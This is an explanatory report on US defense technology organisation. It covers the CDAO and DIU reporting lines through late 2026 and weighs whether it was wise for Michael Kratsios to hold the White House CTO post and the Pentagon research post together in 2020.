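So far, the prediction that AI would lose priority looks wrong. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), Michael told Congress in May that more than 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, in its first five months. One Army headquarters had used it to write a complete set of exercise orders in six weeks, which had previously taken six to nine months. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said the transfer had made AI more prominent and allowed the office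 to move faster.

Both men were defending an arrangement they worked in, and the transfer may not have caused the growth in use. AI models had improved, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing the whole department to adopt them. Oversight has also lagged behind. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

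### The CDAO and DIU in late 2026

The DIU has also moved in and out of the research office. In 2020 it reported to the R&E under secretary, an arrangement that senior defense officials reportedly thought had "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service. In the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2024, Congress then required the DIU's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. This lends some support to Shanahan's concern about the CDAO.

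Breaking Defense reported that Michael nevertheless took control of the DIU in August 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth grouped it with the CDAO, DARPA and three other organizations under Michael. The DIU's director continued to report directly to the secretary, according to DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026). The arrangement was unchanged in October, when Travis Metz became acting director, according to Vincent's *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (2026).

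| Organization | Late 2020 | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main office for putting AI into use | JAIC, under the chief information officer | CDAO, under the deputy secretary | Super Intelligence Office (the renamed CDAO), probably still under the R&E under secretary |
| DIU | Under the R&E under secretary | Under the secretary of defense | In the group led by the R&E under secretary, but its director reports to the secretary |
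| DARPA | Under the R&E under secretary | Under the R&E under secretary | Under the R&E under secretary |

In July 2026 the DIU replaced its seven priorities, one of which was AI, with three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", which are networks that connect sensors to weapons (Bennet, 2026, *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment*). AI is no longer a separate priority, but all three new ones are likely to use it.

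The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Existing programs were to continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and the announcement included no change to the reporting line. The office was under Michael in May and probably still is. But Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon had since removed most of the leadership details from the office's website, and that its spokespeople did not describe the office's current structure when asked.

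## Was it wise for one person to hold both posts?

The double role was reasonable as a stopgap but a poor way to run the Pentagon's research for longer than that. The Pentagon job was too large to do part-time. Closer cooperation with the White House, the main benefit supporters could hope for, did not require one person to hold both posts. Commentators argued about Kratsios's qualifications, his time and his links to Peter Thiel. The further objection that the two jobs had conflicting priorities comes from comparing the job descriptions, not from a named critic.

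### Qualifications

Kratsios had no scientific training and had never worked in defense. Defense One's *Peter Thiel's New Man In The Defense Department* noted that he would have fewer academic credentials than most of the program managers under him. A former official who had advised on technology at both the White House and the Pentagon told Defense One he was a "weird pick". Griffin, by contrast, had a doctorate and five master's degrees, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

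The Pentagon also had a more conventional candidate in Mark Lewis, the former Air Force chief scientist. Mehta (2020) reported in *Michael Kratsios White House CTO named to top Pentagon tech job* that the Pentagon had named Lewis temporary acting under secretary the week before. GeekWire reported rumors that Lewis would succeed Griffin, but he became Kratsios's deputy instead.

Supporters answered that the Pentagon needed a different kind of experience. Esper had asked for someone used to working with industry. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told GeekWire that the Pentagon needed closer ties to places like Silicon Valley and that Kratsios was "ideally positioned" to help. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the JAIC, said he "could not think of anyone better" to follow Griffin. Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence community's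 advanced research agency before founding CSET, told The Washington Times that Kratsios was "one of the most talented public servants I've worked with."

Matheny's and Shanahan's opinions carry some weight because both had run technical organizations in government. They praised Kratsios for promoting new technology and working with agencies, companies and allies, but neither said he knew how to judge a weapons program.

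But Griffin's expertise had not kept the office out of trouble. In 2019 he tried to cancel the Pentagon's standing contract with JASON, a group of prominent scientists that advises the government. Congress gave the contract to another under secretary, as Thomas recounted. For a few months, a politically skilled chief with an expert deputy was a defensible choice if they had enough time for the work.

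### Time

Neither man had much time to spare, since Lewis also kept his previous job. Thomas wrote that the Pentagon's research portfolio had "challenged even seasoned, full-time administrators." Kratsios later described the R&E office and the agencies under it in his résumé as a ten-thousand-person organization. OSTP had 58 staff in April 2019, according to a senator's question in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025).

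There seems to be no detailed public account of how Kratsios divided his week. The best available clue is a list of his public statements, which he gave the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025. It has 12 news items from the months when he held both posts. Four were about Pentagon business: two on the 5G test bases, one on drones and one on the hypersonics agreement with Australia. The other eight were about White House or civilian matters, such as quantum research institutes, commercial drones and the use of AI by civilian agencies.

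The list is a poor measure of Kratsios's working hours. He compiled it for a White House nomination, so he had reason to favor civilian work, and he left out his talk with Nand Mulchandani at the Pentagon's AI symposium. But he clearly kept up a busy White House agenda throughout.

GeekWire noted a recent precedent for the double role. Earlier in 2020, OSTP director Kelvin Droegemeier had also served as acting director of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. That arrangement lasted a little over two months, while the Senate considered a permanent director. Kratsios held his two posts for more than six months, and the Pentagon's research budget was far larger than the foundation's budget.

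It is hard to identify any particular harm from the shortage of time. The 5G plan lacked milestones, a failure one might expect from overstretched leaders, but nothing directly connects that failure to the shortage of time.

### The Thiel connection

Before Kratsios went to the Pentagon, critics had raised his links to Thiel. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company, and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in Anduril, which makes military technology. Palantir and Anduril both had Pentagon contracts. Moran (2019) argued in *Revolving Door Project Probes Thiel's White House Connection* that Thiel could profit from the government's AI spending, which Kratsios was promoting. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government appointments, requested any emails between Kratsios and Thiel's companies. Moran did not identify a decision Kratsios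 had made in those companies' favor.

The Pentagon appointment made the concern more serious. Kratsios mainly influenced policy as US chief technology officer, but as acting under secretary he also oversaw the Defense Innovation Unit and its purchases from commercial companies.

The former official who spoke to Defense One nevertheless thought that the overlap need not be a concern. The Pentagon had spent years trying to improve its relations with the technology industry, and Kratsios came from that world. But the official doubted whether he would be a good ambassador to it. Thiel had made enemies there, partly by attacking Google as too accommodating to China, and the official thought the appointment was good news mainly for "the Peter Thiel portion of Silicon Valley". If the official was right, that weakened Esper's case for choosing Kratsios.

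Little in Kratsios's financial records suggests that he stood to gain personally. ProPublica's *Michael John Kotsakas Kratsios* reproduces his disclosure from when he joined the White House in 2017, which lists no holding in Palantir or Anduril. Thiel Capital still owed him severance pay and a bonus based on its financial performance, but the bonus was due by March 2018, more than two years before he joined the Pentagon. He also kept a retirement plan from the firm, but the firm no longer paid into it.

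The 2017 disclosure cannot show whether he agreed in 2020 to stay out of decisions about Thiel-backed companies. It also cannot show whether he gave former colleagues easier access or a more sympathetic hearing, which was Moran's other worry.

Senate confirmation gives the public more information about such conflicts. Emil Michael, the current under secretary, signed an agreement with the Office of Government Ethics and promised to certify within 90 days of confirmation that he had complied. The Senate had examined Kratsios in 2019, but for a White House job with no authority over the DIU. Because he took the Pentagon post in an acting capacity, senators had no new confirmation hearing where they could ask about his connections to defense companies.

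### Advising both the president and the Pentagon

The two jobs also came with different duties, one to the president and the other to the secretary of defense. When civilian and military users compete for the same resource, one person cannot fully do both jobs, because the president's adviser should weigh both sides and the Pentagon's adviser should make the military's case as strongly as possible.

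The mid-band spectrum release was a conflict of this kind, because 5G carriers wanted frequencies that military radars were using. Larry Kudlow directed the National Economic Council, one of the White House offices behind the release. On the day of the appointment, he praised Kratsios's work on the national 5G strategy and told The Washington Times that the Pentagon was "lucky to have him". White House supporters of 5G had an obvious reason to welcome an ally in a senior Pentagon job.

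Even so, there is no sign that the double role weakened the military's position. The joint team had done most of its work before Kratsios arrived, and the final rules protected important military sites. It is impossible to tell whether a research chief with no White House job would have asked for more. The release also did not test how Kratsios would handle a disagreement between his two employers, because the defense secretary and the White House chief of staff led the effort together. The Ligado dispute might have been a harder test, but the Pentagon had already taken its position.

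Research budgets created a similar difficulty. One might expect a Pentagon research chief to resist the administration's proposed cut to military science and technology for 2021. But Kratsios had helped draft the administration's research priorities, and in August 2020, a month into the Pentagon job, he spoke publicly about its plan to raise AI and quantum funding by 30%. This made it awkward for him to argue for a different balance of funding, although the budget request was already before Congress.

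The disagreement over spectrum continued into 2025. At his confirmation hearing that February, Kratsios said the government could free more spectrum for commercial use without compromising national security, and that OSTP's scientists should help solve the technical problems. The Pentagon and its allies in Congress were resisting, according to Axios' *Key Trump tech nominees face Congress* (2025). With different people in the two posts, each side could at least make its own case.

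### The case for one holder

The best argument for combining the posts is that a US CTO can only try to persuade agencies, while the Pentagon post let Kratsios directly supervise some of their research. The subjects also overlapped. Mehta noted that Kratsios was already the White House's point person on AI and 5G, which were both part of the Pentagon job.

Kratsios treated the two jobs as continuous. According to CSET, when Matheny asked him in August 2020 how his earlier experience had informed the new role, he talked about his three and a half years of promoting American leadership in emerging technologies. Matheny had predicted that Kratsios would connect the research office with the armed forces, "from the labs to the field."

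Having one person in both posts could plausibly save time and prevent misunderstandings. But the mid-band release was mostly worked out while Griffin still ran the Pentagon's research office, so it is better evidence that separate officials can cooperate. The team succeeded because senior leaders on both sides wanted an agreement and assigned people to work on it. Any advantage from the double role was also temporary, since Kratsios left both posts on the same day.

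### Scale AI and the Revolving Door Project's criticism

In March 2021, within ten weeks of leaving the Pentagon, Kratsios joined Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. As managing director, he oversaw its business with governments and its dealings with policymakers, according to his résumé. In 2022 he also sat on the board of managers of Improbable U.S. Defense & National Security. He left Scale AI in January 2025. (Two of his answers to the Senate give January 2024, but his résumé and employment history both give 2025.)

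The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (July 2026) criticized this movement between industry and government. It reported that Scale AI spent $3.2 million on lobbying from 2021 to 2024, partly to influence the annual defense authorization bills. The company also won seven Pentagon contracts, worth $12.3 million, during Trump's second term. Mathews (2024) noted in *How Peter Thiel's network of right-wing techies is infiltrating the White House* that Founders Fund had invested in Scale AI too.

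These facts justify scrutiny but do not show favoritism. The Revolving Door Project named no contract that Kratsios had influenced, and OSTP does not award the Pentagon's contracts. In his Senate questionnaire, Kratsios answered "None" when asked about any activity to influence legislation in the previous ten years. That answer is compatible with his résumé, because dealing with policymakers does not always mean lobbying on a bill.

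Kratsios had a large financial interest in Scale AI when he returned to government. ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* lists shares and vested options, each worth between $1 million and $5 million, which he promised to sell. He held none of these assets in 2020, so they cannot show that he had a conflict of interest while at the Pentagon. They are more relevant to whether officials who oversee military technology should move so quickly to companies that sell it.

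### Two officials since 2025

Kratsios became director of OSTP in March 2025, a more senior White House job than his earlier one. His 2026 *Public Financial Disclosure Report* lists no other federal position in the previous 12 months. Emil Michael has held the Pentagon post since May 2025. Having different people in the two jobs does not show that the administration regretted the double role, because the circumstances were different. In 2020 Trump was filling a sudden vacancy six months before his term ended, while in 2025 he was staffing a new administration.

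The two officials now coordinate mainly through government-wide plans. On 21 July 2026, Kratsios and Vought (2026) sent all departments *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, which sets out the administration's research priorities for the fiscal year 2028 budget. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, so the Pentagon has a strong reason to take them seriously.

In August, the White House released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which the law requires the OSTP director to submit to Congress. According to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), it was the first White House document with that title since 1995. Agencies are supposed to plan their national security research in line with it. OSTP and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, will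 then coordinate more detailed plans for each critical technology.

MeriTalk reported that Kratsios said the strategy should focus more American research on military capabilities, homeland defense and economic security. He is therefore still trying to align civilian research with military needs, but now from the White House, without a Pentagon post.

Michael sets the Pentagon's own priorities. He told Congress in May 2026 that the list of 14 critical technology areas he inherited was too long to be useful, and that he had cut it to six after consulting the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and industry. He listed the six as applied AI; biomanufacturing; quantum technology and battlefield information; directed energy, such as lasers; hypersonics; and "contested logistics", which means supplying forces under attack.

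The White House's list is longer than Michael's list of six areas. It covers most of the same technologies and adds semiconductors and nuclear energy, but it has no separate category for logistics. Some difference makes sense because the White House is planning for the whole government, while Michael is choosing what the military needs soonest.
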